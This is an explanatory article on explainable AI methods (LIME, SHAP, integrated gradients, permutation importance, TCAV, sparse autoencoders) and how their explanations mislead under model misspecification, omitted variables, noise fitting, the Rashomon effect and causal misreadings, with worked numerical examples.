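# When the assumptions behind explainable AI fail: misspecified models, data artifacts and adversarial attacks

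## What do explanation tools do, and what do they assume?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine learning that develops ways to show people why a model gives the outputs it does. The field exists because nobody writes down the rules of a modern model. A training algorithm adjusts thousands or billions of numbers until the model's predictions match a set of examples, and people can learn very little from those numbers about which facts in an input led to a given output. An *explanation method*, or explainer, takes a trained model, and usually some data, and reports what the model's outputs depend on. Engineers use explainers to debug models, auditors use them to look for forbidden criteria such as race, and scientists use them to find patterns that a model has learned from data.

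Many explainers produce a *feature attribution*, a score for each input feature's contribution to a prediction. A feature may be a patient's age, a word in a text or a pixel. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) distinguishes local methods, which explain one prediction, from global methods, which explain the model as a whole. It also distinguishes a feature's *effect*, which is how the prediction changes when the feature changes, from its *importance*, which is how much of the model's accuracy depends on it.

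These scores all depend on assumptions, so they are not direct measurements. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, reviewed 105 works on attribution and concluded that no method is free of them. Every method defines, explicitly or implicitly, what it means for a feature to be absent and what to compare the prediction with.

### Methods for a single prediction

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME makes many perturbed copies of the input, each with a random selection of its parts removed: words deleted from a text, or patches of an image greyed out. It runs the model on every copy, gives more weight to the copies that stay close to the original, and fits a simple linear model to the results:

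$$\min_g \; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $f$ is the original model, $z$ is a perturbed copy, and $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros recording which parts the copy kept. $D$ is a distance, $\sigma$ sets how far away a copy can be and still count as close, and $\Omega$ penalises a $g$ with too many terms. The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation. $g$ is a *surrogate model*, a simple model fitted to the outputs of a complex one to explain it.

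Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out two limits of their method. If the model curves sharply even close to the input, there may be no linear $g$ that describes it. The chosen parts also cannot express some behaviour. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", switching patches on and off will not reveal the role of the tint. They suggested measuring how well $g$ fits the model on the perturbed copies and showing the result to the user.

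SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a joint payoff among players who contributed to it together. In an explanation, the features are the players and the prediction is the payoff. Let $v(S)$ be the expected prediction when only the features in the set $S$ are known. With $d$ features in total, forming the set $N$, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

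$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average change in the expected prediction when that feature is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the features one at a time.

A small case shows the arithmetic. Suppose a model predicts exam marks from hours of study and hours of sleep per day:

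$$f = 40 + 3\cdot\text{study} + 2\cdot\text{sleep}$$

The average student studies 6 hours and sleeps 7, so the average prediction is 40 + 18 + 14 = 72. One student studies 10 hours and sleeps 5, and the model predicts 80. How much of the 8-point difference belongs to each habit? Assume for the moment that the two habits vary independently. Then:

- with neither habit known, the expected prediction is 72;
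- with only study known, it is 40 + 30 + 14 = 84;
- with only sleep known, it is 40 + 18 + 10 = 68;
- with both known, it is 80.

Revealing study first adds 12 points, and sleep then takes away 4. In the other order sleep takes away 4 and study adds 12. Study gets +12, sleep gets −4, and the two sum to 8. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, give a shortcut for linear models with independent features: multiply each coefficient by the feature's distance from its average. That yields 3 × (10 − 6) = 12 and 2 × (5 − 7) = −4, as it should. (The paper prints the model's constant, here 40, as the starting value. That holds only if every feature averages zero. Here the starting value has to be 72, or the total does not reach 80.)

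This answer is uncontroversial because the effects add up and the order of revealing makes no difference. That changes when features interact. Sarpong and Commey use the model $f = x_1x_2$ at the input (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the reference point, each feature gets half the credit, but with (1, 0), the second feature gets all of it. Both answers are correct for the same model, given their reference points.

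Lundberg and Lee proved that among additive explanations, which split a prediction into a sum of feature scores, only Shapley values have three properties. The scores add up to the prediction, missing features get zero, and a feature's score never falls when its contribution grows. The theorem doesn't specify how to choose $v$. SHAP's definition uses the conditional expectation, the average prediction over cases that share the known feature values. That average is hard to estimate, so common implementations assume independent features and replace the unknown ones with values from a reference sample, the *background data*. Sarpong and Commey call this the interventional choice, and note that it agrees with the conditional one in general only when the features are independent. An exact calculation also needs $2^d$ values of $v$, so the KernelSHAP variant estimates the scores with a LIME-style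 regression whose weights come from Shapley's formula.

For neural networks, explanations based on the gradient take less computation. The gradient $\partial f/\partial x_i$ measures how fast the output changes when feature $i$ changes slightly, and plotting its size for every pixel of an image gives a *saliency map*. However, the gradient can miss a feature's effect where the function is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x)=1-\max(0,\,1-x)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 and then stays level. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so this method assigns the feature no importance, although moving it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

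Their remedy, *integrated gradients*, adds up the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ (for images, often an all-black picture) to the input:

$$\text{IG}_i=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the flat example, with baseline 0, the slope is 1 along half of the line and 0 along the other half. The average slope is therefore ½, and the feature gets 2 × ½ = 1, the full change. The scores always sum to $f(x)-f(x')$, but they can differ from Shapley's. For the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns the whole change to $x_1$, while the Shapley calculation splits it equally between the two features. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that the choice between these answers is somewhat subjective.

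They also argued that their method was the only one of its kind to satisfy certain axioms. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) then proved four corrected versions, each for a stated class of methods and set of axioms. Such uniqueness is worth having, but it does not make the axioms the right ones for a given user.

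### Methods for a whole model

*Permutation importance*, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, measures how much worse a model gets when one feature turns into noise. The analyst shuffles one column of the data, so that each student gets some other student's hours of study, and runs the model again without retraining it:

$$\text{PFI}_j=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[L\big(y_i,f(x_i^{(j)})\big)-L\big(y_i,f(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

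$L$ is the prediction error, $y_i$ is the true outcome, and $x_i^{(j)}$ is row $i$ with the shuffled value in column $j$. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) uses a closely related measure, the ratio of the two errors, and calls it "model reliance". The ratio measures how much one particular model relies on a column, and another model with the same accuracy may rely on other columns.

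A *partial dependence plot*, from Jerome Friedman's work of the same year, shows an effect instead of an importance. The analyst sets one feature to the same value $t$ in every row, averages the predictions, and repeats this for a range of values:

$$\text{PD}_j(t)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}f(t,\,x_{i,-j})$$

where $x_{i,-j}$ is everything in row $i$ except feature $j$. For the exam model the plot for study is a straight line, 54 + 3 × study. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) still counts both techniques among the most popular.

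Shuffling a column and overwriting it can both create inputs unlike any in the training data. In the exam model, study and sleep hours are not independent, because a day has 24 hours. If we shuffle the study column, some row may end up with 15 hours of study and 10 hours of sleep. The model will return a prediction for that 25-hour day, but no training example constrained that prediction. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) argues that permutation methods put significant weight on such predictions when features depend on one another.

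### Methods that look inside a network

Pixels are poor units for a human explanation, since people think in terms of stripes and wheels. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which lets the user choose the concept. To test whether stripes matter to the label "zebra", the user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. Each picture produces a list of numbers, its *activations*, at a chosen layer of the network. A linear classifier learns to separate the striped activations from the random ones, and the direction at right angles to its boundary, $v_C$, is the concept activation vector. The sensitivity of the zebra score to stripes is then

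$$S_C(x)=\nabla h\big(a(x)\big)\cdot v_C$$

where $a(x)$ is the activation and $h$ maps it to the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which $S_C$ is positive. It counts signs and ignores sizes, so a weak but consistent influence scores as high as a strong one.

Even a meaningless set of pictures yields some direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, against fresh random pictures. They keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

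With a *sparse autoencoder* nobody chooses the concepts in advance. It is a second network trained to rewrite another model's activations as a sparse combination of features that researchers hope to be able to read. In its basic form it turns an activation $a$ into a long list $s$, most of whose entries are zero, and rebuilds $a$ from that list:

$$s=\max(0,\,W_e a+b_e),\qquad \hat a=W_d s+b_d,\qquad \text{minimise } \|a-\hat a\|^2+\lambda\|s\|_1$$

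The first term of the objective rewards accurate rebuilding, and the second rewards using few entries. Researchers use the tool mostly on language models. They look at the texts that activate an entry and give it a label, such as "legal language". A "feature" here is an internal pattern of the model, whereas above it was a part of the input. Both steps can introduce error, because the rebuilt activation never quite equals the original and the label is a guess from a limited set of examples.

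### The model question and the world question

SHAP assigned +12 points to the student's ten hours of study. A reader may want to know how this model uses study hours. This is the model question, and we can answer it from the formula. The reader may also want to know how study relates to marks among real students. This is the world question, and it concerns the *data-generating process*, the real-world mechanism that produced the inputs and outcomes.

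The standard of correctness differs between the two. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) points out that an explanation correctly showing a model's reliance on an irrelevant correlation is a good explanation of the model. A *suppressor variable* carries no information about the outcome by itself, but it gets a high importance score because the model uses it to cancel noise in another feature.

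In practice people slide from the model question to the world question without noticing. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) describes the slide in business research, where "this feature raises the predicted outcome" turns into "this feature raises the outcome" a sentence later. Each step of that slide needs a premise of its own. For the exam model:

1. *The model adds three points per hour of study.* This needs only a faithful explainer, one that matches what the model computes.
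2. *Among students who sleep equally long, those who study an hour more score three points higher on average.* This also needs the model's predictions to match average marks, for the kinds of students in question, closely enough that the slope is not an accident of the sample.
3. *One more hour of study would raise this student's mark by three points.* This needs, on top of that, the absence of hidden causes, such as motivation, that drive both study and marks.

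(The claim that an extra hour is worth twelve points fails at the first step, since the 12 covers the whole gap between this student and the average. Sarpong and Commey list that misreading among those they have met in published applied work.)

The second step is possible, with care. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* with data on Portuguese schoolchildren. A linear model that predicts the mathematics grade from the Portuguese grade has a slope of 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.91. If the linear form is right, the slope represents the strength of association between the two grades. A neural network given all the available features cuts the squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but none of its individual weights represents anything in the school. They propose interpreting the network as a whole,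 using only quantities that correspond to a defined property of the outcome's distribution given the inputs, and attaching a margin of error. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) cautions that an error bar computed for one fixed model is too narrow, because it leaves out how much the explanation would have changed had the model learned from a different sample.

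Even then, Freiesleben and colleagues say, the result is an association unless the researcher adds further assumptions. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, direct their argument at the third step. Scientists usually check the model's outputs against outcomes and the explanation against the model. Neither check tests how the phenomenon works, so even perfect results on both would not show whether the explanation is true of the phenomenon. For example, a model could forecast storms very accurately from a barometer's needle, and a faithful explainer would name the needle, but the needle does not cause storms. Oh and Jin apply the argument to detailed accounts of a network's internal circuits as well as to feature scores.

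Oh and Jin hold that reliable tracking is enough for prediction but not for claims about mechanism, which seems right. They also say explanations can suggest hypotheses, provided that outside theory or experiments support them. This conflicts less with Freiesleben and colleagues than it appears to, because they defend conclusions about associations, while Oh and Jin reject causal conclusions drawn without such support.

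Explainers sometimes lack the information needed to give the true answer. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) considers a disease with a known cause and a model trained on age, blood pressure and similar records. If the cause is not among the recorded features, no explainer can identify it, and one may give age as the cause instead.

### The assumptions, and how each can break

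An explainer can correctly describe a model that misdescribes the world or has learned from contaminated data. Using an explanation to understand the model therefore requires fewer of the following assumptions than using it to understand the world.

| Assumption | Needed for | How it can break | What the user then sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model fits the process | World question | The model lacks a relevant variable or has the wrong form (*model misspecification*) | A correct account of a wrong relationship |
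| The explanation's form suits the model | Both | Features interact, or the model curves sharply near the input, while the explanation is a short sum | Tidy scores that miss the interaction |
| Features can vary independently | Both, for methods that shuffle or replace values one by one | Features depend on one another, so the explainer feeds the model impossible combinations (*out-of-distribution inputs*) | Scores that reflect guesswork on cases that never occur |
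| The training data carry the intended signal | World question | A *spurious signal*, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray, matches the label | High scores for the tag, or for the region around it |
| The explanation reflects what the model learned | Both | The method mostly traces the input, for instance the edges in a picture | A plausible map that an untrained model would also produce |
| Nearby inputs get similar explanations | Both, when one case stands for others | The model's gradient jumps, or the explainer's random sampling varies | Different reasons for near-identical cases |
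| Nobody has tampered with model or data | Both | Someone alters an input, the background data or the model | The explanation that the manipulator chose |

The assumption in the second row can never hold completely. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) cites the general principle that any explanation simpler than the model must differ from it on some inputs. The difference matters if the user cares about those inputs.

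The assumption in the row on nearby inputs is contentious. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) explicitly assumes that the model's decision boundary is probably simple around any one point and that similar points admit similar explanations. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) finds a related assumption behind much of the work on language models, which implies that an explainer is unfaithful if it gives different interpretations for similar inputs with similar outputs. But Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, point out that the model's own behaviour may change abruptly between two similar cases, and a faithful explanation should then change too. An unstable explanation is therefore a reason to investigate, but does not by itself show that the explainer is unfaithful.

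When an explanation looks odd, the fault may lie in the data, the model or the explainer, and the odd result alone rarely shows which. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that they could think of no experimental test that distinguished a faulty attribution method from a faulty model or from side effects of altering the input. They therefore turned to axioms that an attribution method should satisfy.

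### Accidental and deliberate failure

Most of the table describes accidents. Features happen to be correlated, a scanner happens to print a tag, and nobody gains from the misleading result. The last row is different, because there somebody wants the explanation to mislead. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, sort such *explanation attacks* by what the attacker changes: the data, the model or both. With $g(f,x)$ for the explanation of model $f$ at input $x$, the simplest attack replaces $x$ with a slightly altered $x'$ such that

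$$f(x')\approx f(x)\quad\text{but}\quad g(f,x')\neq g(f,x)$$

The prediction stays the same while the explanation changes. An attacker who controls the model can instead replace $f$ with an $f'$ that gives almost the same predictions but different explanations.

Accidental failures and deliberate attacks often involve the same weakness. If an explainer queries a model about impossible inputs, such as 25-hour days, the answers will be arbitrary unless the model's owner has prepared it to give convenient ones. A company with something to hide may not need to tamper with its model. LIME and SHAP can disagree even when each is correct by its own definition, and Bove and colleagues note that such a company can publish whichever explanation suits it.

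How much a test shows also depends on whether someone is trying to hide failures. Suppose an auditor checks an explainer on a few hundred ordinary cases and finds no problem. If failures occur by chance and the cases are typical of those the model will be used on, this is decent evidence that failures are uncommon. It is very weak evidence if the model's owner wants to hide failures and knows how the auditor picks the cases.

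## What does an explanation show when the model does not fit the world?

A faithful explainer reproduces its model's mistakes, whether the model has the wrong form, lacks a relevant variable or has learned noise. The scores don't show that the model is wrong, because an explainer returns the same kind of numbers for a bad model as for a good one.

### When the model has the wrong shape

Suppose that an outcome is exactly the square of one feature, $Y=X^2$, and that an analyst fits a straight line to it by least squares. The slope of the line is

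$$b=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}=\frac{E[X^3]-E[X]\,E[X^2]}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

If $X$ is uniform on [−1, 1] (every value in that range is equally likely), then $E[X]$ and $E[X^3]$ are both 0, so the slope is 0. The best line is flat, at a height of 1/3, and a faithful explainer gives $X$ a score of zero. If the process stays the same but $X$ is uniform on [0, 1], the numerator is 1/4 − 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/12. The variance is also 1/12, so the slope is 1, and the same explainer attributes the prediction entirely to $X$.

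The second line predicts well within the sampled range, where it accounts for 94% of the variance in $Y$, although its slope is always 1 and the true curve's slope rises from 0 to 2. Outside that range it fails badly. At $X=-1$ it predicts about −1.17, but the true value is 1.

Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2020), in *Explaining the data or explaining a model?*, simulated a similar case with five features, each uniform on [−1, 1], and an outcome that is a weighted sum of their squares. A straight line fitted to the outcome against one of the most heavily weighted features explained about 0.4% of the variance. The Shapley values they calculated from linear fits did not show the outcome's dependence on the features either.

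A larger sample does not help, since it only estimates the same flat line more precisely. Vowels (2020), in *Misspecification and Unreliable Interpretations in Psychology and Social Science*, calls this problem *functional misspecification* and warns that replication may reinforce the flawed conclusion. Linear models and simple correlations are the most common tools in psychology, so the warning applies to a lot of published work.

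A model that assumes the wrong kind of relationship can also assign importance to an irrelevant feature. Vowels took two predictors from an American health survey and generated outcomes from them with a formula that could shift gradually from linear to quadratic. Vowels then added a third variable that had no effect on the outcome, and fitted a logistic regression and an XGBoost model. Logistic regression passes a weighted sum of the features through an S-shaped curve, while XGBoost builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. As the relationship became more curved, the logistic regression predicted worse and its coefficient for the irrelevant variable grew. XGBoost's error stayed low, and the Shapley-based importance of the irrelevant variable stayed near zero. When the relationship was close to linear, though, the logistic regression predicted better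 than XGBoost.

That result goes against the common belief that linear models are safe because people can read their coefficients directly. Vowels points out that in a misspecified model, both the sizes and the order of the coefficients can be arbitrary.

### When a variable is missing

Let $Y=X_1+X_2$, where both features have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8. A linear model that has both features finds the correct coefficients, 1 and 1. If the data set has no column for $X_2$, the best coefficient for $X_1$ becomes

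$$1+1\times\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X_1,X_2)}{\mathrm{Var}(X_1)}=1.8$$

because $X_1$ now stands in for the part of $X_2$ that moves with it. For a person one unit above average on $X_1$, the SHAP score for that feature rises from 1 to 1.8. The smaller model still accounts for 90% of the variance, so its accuracy would not alarm anybody.

Omitting a variable can also reverse the sign of a coefficient. If the true process is $Y=X_1-2X_2$, with the same correlation, leaving out $X_2$ changes the coefficient of $X_1$ from 1 to 1 − 1.6 = −0.6.

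The figure 1.8 correctly describes the association between $X_1$ and $Y$, because people with one more unit of $X_1$ have 1.8 more units of $Y$ on average. But it is wrong as a measure of what $X_1$ contributes among people with the same $X_2$, which is how readers usually understand the claim that a feature "matters".

The same dependence on the list of variables appears in real data. In *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2025) analysed records from the American credit-scoring company FICO on 10,459 people, including whether each repaid a line of credit within two years. They started with one feature, the percentage of a person's credit accounts that carry a balance. It seemed important, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. As they added other features, the interval came to include zero, so the fuller data set no longer supported the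 conclusion that this feature was important. An outside agency's risk score, the third feature to enter, remained important however many others they added.

### When the model has learned noise

Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, compared a model that is too simple, one that is too flexible and one that fits well. They generated data from

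$$Y=X_1^2+X_2-5X_1X_2+\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise, and gave the models a third feature that has no effect. They then drew partial dependence plots for each model and compared them with the true curves.

| Model | Error on training data | Error on new data | Partial dependence plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | High | High | Straight lines, where the truth is curved |
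| Random forest (the average of many decision trees) | Low | Much higher | Jagged curves, worst at the ends of each feature's range |
| Support vector machine (here a kind that fits smooth curves) | Low | Low | Closest to the truth |

The linear regression *underfits* because it is too rigid to follow the pattern. The random forest *overfits*, meaning it has adapted to chance variation in the training sample. A reader who saw only the forest's plots might look for a reason behind each bump in the curve, even though the bumps only reflect that chance variation.

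In their most extreme example, Molnar and colleagues generated 20 independent features and an outcome unrelated to any of them, so the best possible model would always predict the average outcome. They trained XGBoost with its default settings on a small sample, and it fitted chance patterns instead. SHAP gave the features clearly nonzero importance, while permutation importance, calculated on new data, was about zero for every feature.

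Both explainers were right. SHAP measures how much the features move the predictions, and these features did move them. Shuffling a column did not reduce accuracy because the predictions here were already worthless guesses. An analyst should use SHAP to find out what the model uses and the shuffling test to find out what helps to predict the outcome.

Noise can also make an irrelevant feature appear to affect the outcome. In another simulation by Molnar and colleagues, nine features affected the outcome and a tenth, $X_1$, did not. They trained a random forest on 100 cases and plotted the partial dependence for $X_1$. The true curve is flat, but the estimated curve may not be. When they repeated the exercise with ten new samples and ten new forests, the curves varied visibly, so a reader who saw only one could mistake noise for a real effect.

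The risk of a false discovery grows with the number of features tested. If an analyst runs independent importance tests on 50 irrelevant features, each at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false discovery is $1-0.95^{50}$, or about 92%. Molnar and colleagues recommend a correction such as Bonferroni's, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, and note that applied work on feature importance often omits such corrections.

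### Accurate models with different explanations

Wang, Ragodos, Feng and Hu reviewed 181 business studies in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* and found that about 42.5% of them, or roughly 77, read explanations of a model as facts about the data.

They then asked when such a reading would be correct, and distinguished two requirements. *Direction alignment* means that the explanation correctly shows whether the outcome tends to rise or fall as a feature increases. *Strength alignment* means that it also gets the relative sizes of the effects right. A marketing manager who only wants to know whether discounts raise sales needs direction alignment, but choosing between discounts and advertising requires strength alignment.

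Wang and colleagues conclude that high predictive accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for alignment. The calculations above support the claim that it is not sufficient. The line fitted on [0, 1] accounts for 94% of the variance but has the wrong slope almost everywhere, and the model without $X_2$ accounts for 90% but nearly doubles a coefficient. The claim that high accuracy is necessary needs a qualification, because even the true relationship predicts poorly when an outcome is mostly random. If $Y$ is $X$ plus noise with nine times the variance of $X$, the correct model has the right slope but accounts for only a tenth of the variance. Accuracy should therefore be judged relative to the best achievable accuracy, which Molnar and colleagues note is unknown in most practical situations.

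Accuracy is insufficient partly because of the *Rashomon effect*. The statistician Leo Breiman introduced the term in 2001, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. It refers to the fact that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. The *Rashomon set* is the collection of all models whose error is within a small tolerance $\epsilon$ of the best model $f^*$:

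$$\mathcal R(\epsilon)=\{f:\ L(f)\le L(f^*)+\epsilon\}$$

The example $Y=X_1+X_2$ shows how much room even a small tolerance leaves. Suppose that both columns are available. A model with the weights $1+d_1$ and $1+d_2$ has an extra squared error of

$$d_1^2+d_2^2+1.6\,d_1d_2$$

If the analyst accepts an extra error of 0.1, which is less than 3% of the variance of $Y$, the weight of $X_1$ can lie anywhere between 0.47 and 1.53. At the low end the model is $0.47X_1+1.42X_2$, and at the high end it is $1.53X_1+0.58X_2$. One makes $X_2$ look three times as important as $X_1$, and the other makes $X_1$ look nearly three times as important as $X_2$. (The range is this wide because the two features are correlated.)

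A large comparison suggests that the problem is common in practice. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained several types of model on 24 data sets and made 93,510 comparisons between models that gave the same predictions. In 35.4% of these comparisons, the SHAP rankings of the features had a correlation below 0.5. Models built from decision trees mostly agreed with one another but often disagreed with linear models. Thackshanaramana gives the example of a defendant whom both kinds of model rate as high-risk. The main factor is prior convictions in XGBoost, with 38% of the attribution, and age in logistic regression, with 42%.

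Thackshanaramana defines two models as making the same predictions if they give the same yes-or-no answers on the data. Their scores can still differ, and the models can behave differently on other inputs. Two models that computed identical scores for every possible input would have identical SHAP values, given the same background data. So the disagreement in SHAP values comes from real differences between the models that don't show up in their yes-or-no answers on the data.

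Thackshanaramana also offers a proof that the gap between model types does not vanish with more data if the true process contains an interaction between features. For example, an outcome might depend on education multiplied by experience. A plain linear model cannot represent that product, so it spreads the weight over education, experience and whatever else correlates with them. The linear model is misspecified here, and its explanation describes the process less well than that of a tree model that has learned the interaction. Some of the disagreement in the study may therefore come from misspecification in one of the two models rather than from two equally good accounts of the process.

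### Is a correct account of a bad model a failure?

A defender of explainers can reply that nothing so far shows a fault in them. SHAP correctly showed that XGBoost used the noise features, and it correctly described the flat line and the model without $X_2$. The mistakes were in the models and in what readers concluded from them.

An explanation can accurately describe a model that does not fit the world, and for some purposes that is all that matters. If a bank has deployed an overfitted model, the chance patterns in that model decided who got a loan, and a rejected applicant has an interest in knowing them, even if a better model would have used other reasons. For a developer, an explanation that shows reliance on noise is evidence for discarding the model, and an explainer that gave more plausible reasons would hide the fault.

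*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) extends this argument. Models in a Rashomon set can make similar predictions on familiar inputs but behave differently on others. The paper argues that explanations should reveal these differences so that people can choose between models on grounds other than accuracy. On this view, explanations should be the same only where the models decide in the same way, so an explainer that gave every accurate model the same scores would be inadequate.

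The reply does not help the 42.5% of business studies whose goal was to learn facts about customers or firms. It also leaves a problem for the defendant. XGBoost and logistic regression may both have faithful explanations, but whoever chose the model also chose the official reason for the decision, probably without meaning to. If the two models are equally accurate, that person cannot justify the choice by accuracy.

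### Why causal readings need more

A model can have the right functional form and include all the right variables, yet still mislead readers about what would happen if a feature changed. Vowels calls the cause *structural misspecification*, meaning that the model does not reflect which variables influence which.

Vowels demonstrates it with 5,000 simulated cases in which every relationship is linear, so that the shape of the model is not the problem. A variable $x_0$ affects another variable $x_1$, which in turn affects the outcome $y$, and one more unit of $x_0$ raises $y$ by 2. A third variable, $x_2$, lowers $x_0$ and also raises $y$ by a separate route, through $x_3$. There are eight candidate predictors, and all of them correlate strongly with the outcome. Vowels ran four regressions:

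| Predictors in the regression | Estimated effect of $x_0$ (truth: 2) | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| $x_0$ alone | 1.28 | When $x_0$ is low, $x_2$ tends to be high and pushes $y$ up, which hides part of the effect |
| $x_0$ and $x_1$ | −0.94 | $x_1$ carries the whole effect of $x_0$, so holding $x_1$ fixed leaves only the distortion from $x_2$ |
| All eight | −0.01 | Once the model has the other variables, $x_0$ adds no further information |
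| $x_0$ and $x_3$ | 2.00 | Holding $x_3$ fixed blocks the separate route |

The third row is the most troubling for users of explainers, because giving the model every available column is standard practice in machine learning. A faithful explainer applied to that regression would correctly report that $x_0$ hardly matters to the model, even though changing $x_0$ in the real world would have a large effect on the outcome. The fourth regression gives the right answer with just two predictors, but choosing those two requires already knowing the causal structure.

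A model can predict an outcome well without showing what causes it. Molnar and colleagues simulated a system with five features and fitted a linear model whose coefficients were nearly equal, between 0.32 and 0.35 in absolute value. The model accounted for 94% of the variance, but only two of the five features caused the outcome. Fitting a model for prediction doesn't separate causes from effects, because an effect of the outcome can predict it as well as a cause does.

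Even if a model relied only on causes of the outcome, its explanation could mislead, because changing one feature in the real world may change others, and explainers usually hold those fixed.

Sarpong and Commey found published applied papers that use attributions to infer which of two features is more important "for the underlying phenomenon", and they hold that no standard method supports such a claim without strong assumptions about the data-generating process. The user needs both a model that closely matches average outcomes and a correct diagram of which variables cause which. According to Molnar and colleagues, a partial dependence plot similarly shows the average causal effect if the model performs well and the other features are exactly the kind that one should hold fixed. In Vowels's example, one should hold $x_3$ fixed but not $x_1$.

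In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in SHAP's own documentation, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues say that SHAP is useful for explaining what a model is doing and for diagnosing problems. They caution against assuming that it also identifies what decision makers should change to get a different outcome. Their coauthors include Scott Lundberg, who introduced SHAP with Lee.

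### How practitioners detect a poor fit

The first check is to measure held-out error, the error on data that the model did not see in training. High error on both training and held-out data suggests underfitting, and a large gap between the two suggests overfitting, as in the simulation with three models. It also helps to compare a simple model with a flexible one. If the flexible model does much better on held-out data, the simple one probably has the wrong shape. If they do about equally well, Molnar and colleagues would prefer the simple one, because people can inspect it directly. Held-out error does not catch every problem. For example, the line fitted on [0, 1] would pass easily on new data from the same range.

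**Attributions on training and validation data.** An analyst can calculate permutation importance on both the training data and held-out data. If a feature scores high on the training data and near zero on the held-out data, the model used it to memorise the sample. This comparison is much less informative with ordinary SHAP scores, because SHAP does not use the true outcomes. In the example with pure noise, SHAP would show reliance on the same useless features on either set. A variant that explains the model's error on each case, instead of its prediction, avoids this weakness.

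Comparing explanations over time can reveal that a model no longer fits. In a simulation by Fryer and colleagues, one feature's effect doubled after deployment while another's faded to zero. As this happened, both features' SHAP scores for the model's error shifted.

A residual is the true outcome minus the prediction. If a model has captured everything its features can predict about the outcome, the residuals should show no pattern when plotted against those features. For the flat line fitted to $Y=X^2$, the residuals form a U when plotted against $X$. A correlation coefficient would not detect this pattern, because least squares guarantees that the residuals have zero linear correlation with every feature in the model.

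Fryer and colleagues therefore use measures such as the distance correlation, which is zero only if two quantities are fully independent. They apply Shapley's formula to it, so that each feature gets a share of the dependence. The analyst does this three times: for the outcomes, for the model's predictions and for the residuals. Their test case is

$$Y=X_1+X_2+5X_3X_4X_5+\varepsilon$$

where $X_4$ and $X_5$ are switches that take the value 0 or 1 with equal probability. $X_3$ has an effect of 5 when both switches are on, which happens in a quarter of cases, and otherwise none. A linear model without interactions can only learn the average, 1.25, and in a large sample it gives the switches a weight of zero. The check exposed this. The predictions depended too much on $X_3$ and too little on the switches, compared with the outcomes, and the residuals still depended on all three. When Fryer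 and colleagues added the missing product to the model, the discrepancies disappeared.

Fryer and colleagues also tried the method on an XGBoost model of mortality, using data from an American health survey. The model's predictions depended more on age than the actual outcomes did and, for women but not for men, less on systolic blood pressure. They present this as a proof of concept, not as a medical result, but an analyst could use such a gap to decide which part of a model to check.

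Residuals cannot reveal every missing variable. When a model of $Y=X_1+X_2$ omits $X_2$, the residual is $X_2-0.8X_1$, which is uncorrelated with $X_1$. If the features follow a normal distribution, the residual is also independent of $X_1$ and looks like noise.

As a diagnostic, Wang and colleagues propose training several good models of equal accuracy, explaining each one and checking whether the explanations match. Where the explanations conflict, at most one can be right about the data, and the analyst should not report any of them as fact.

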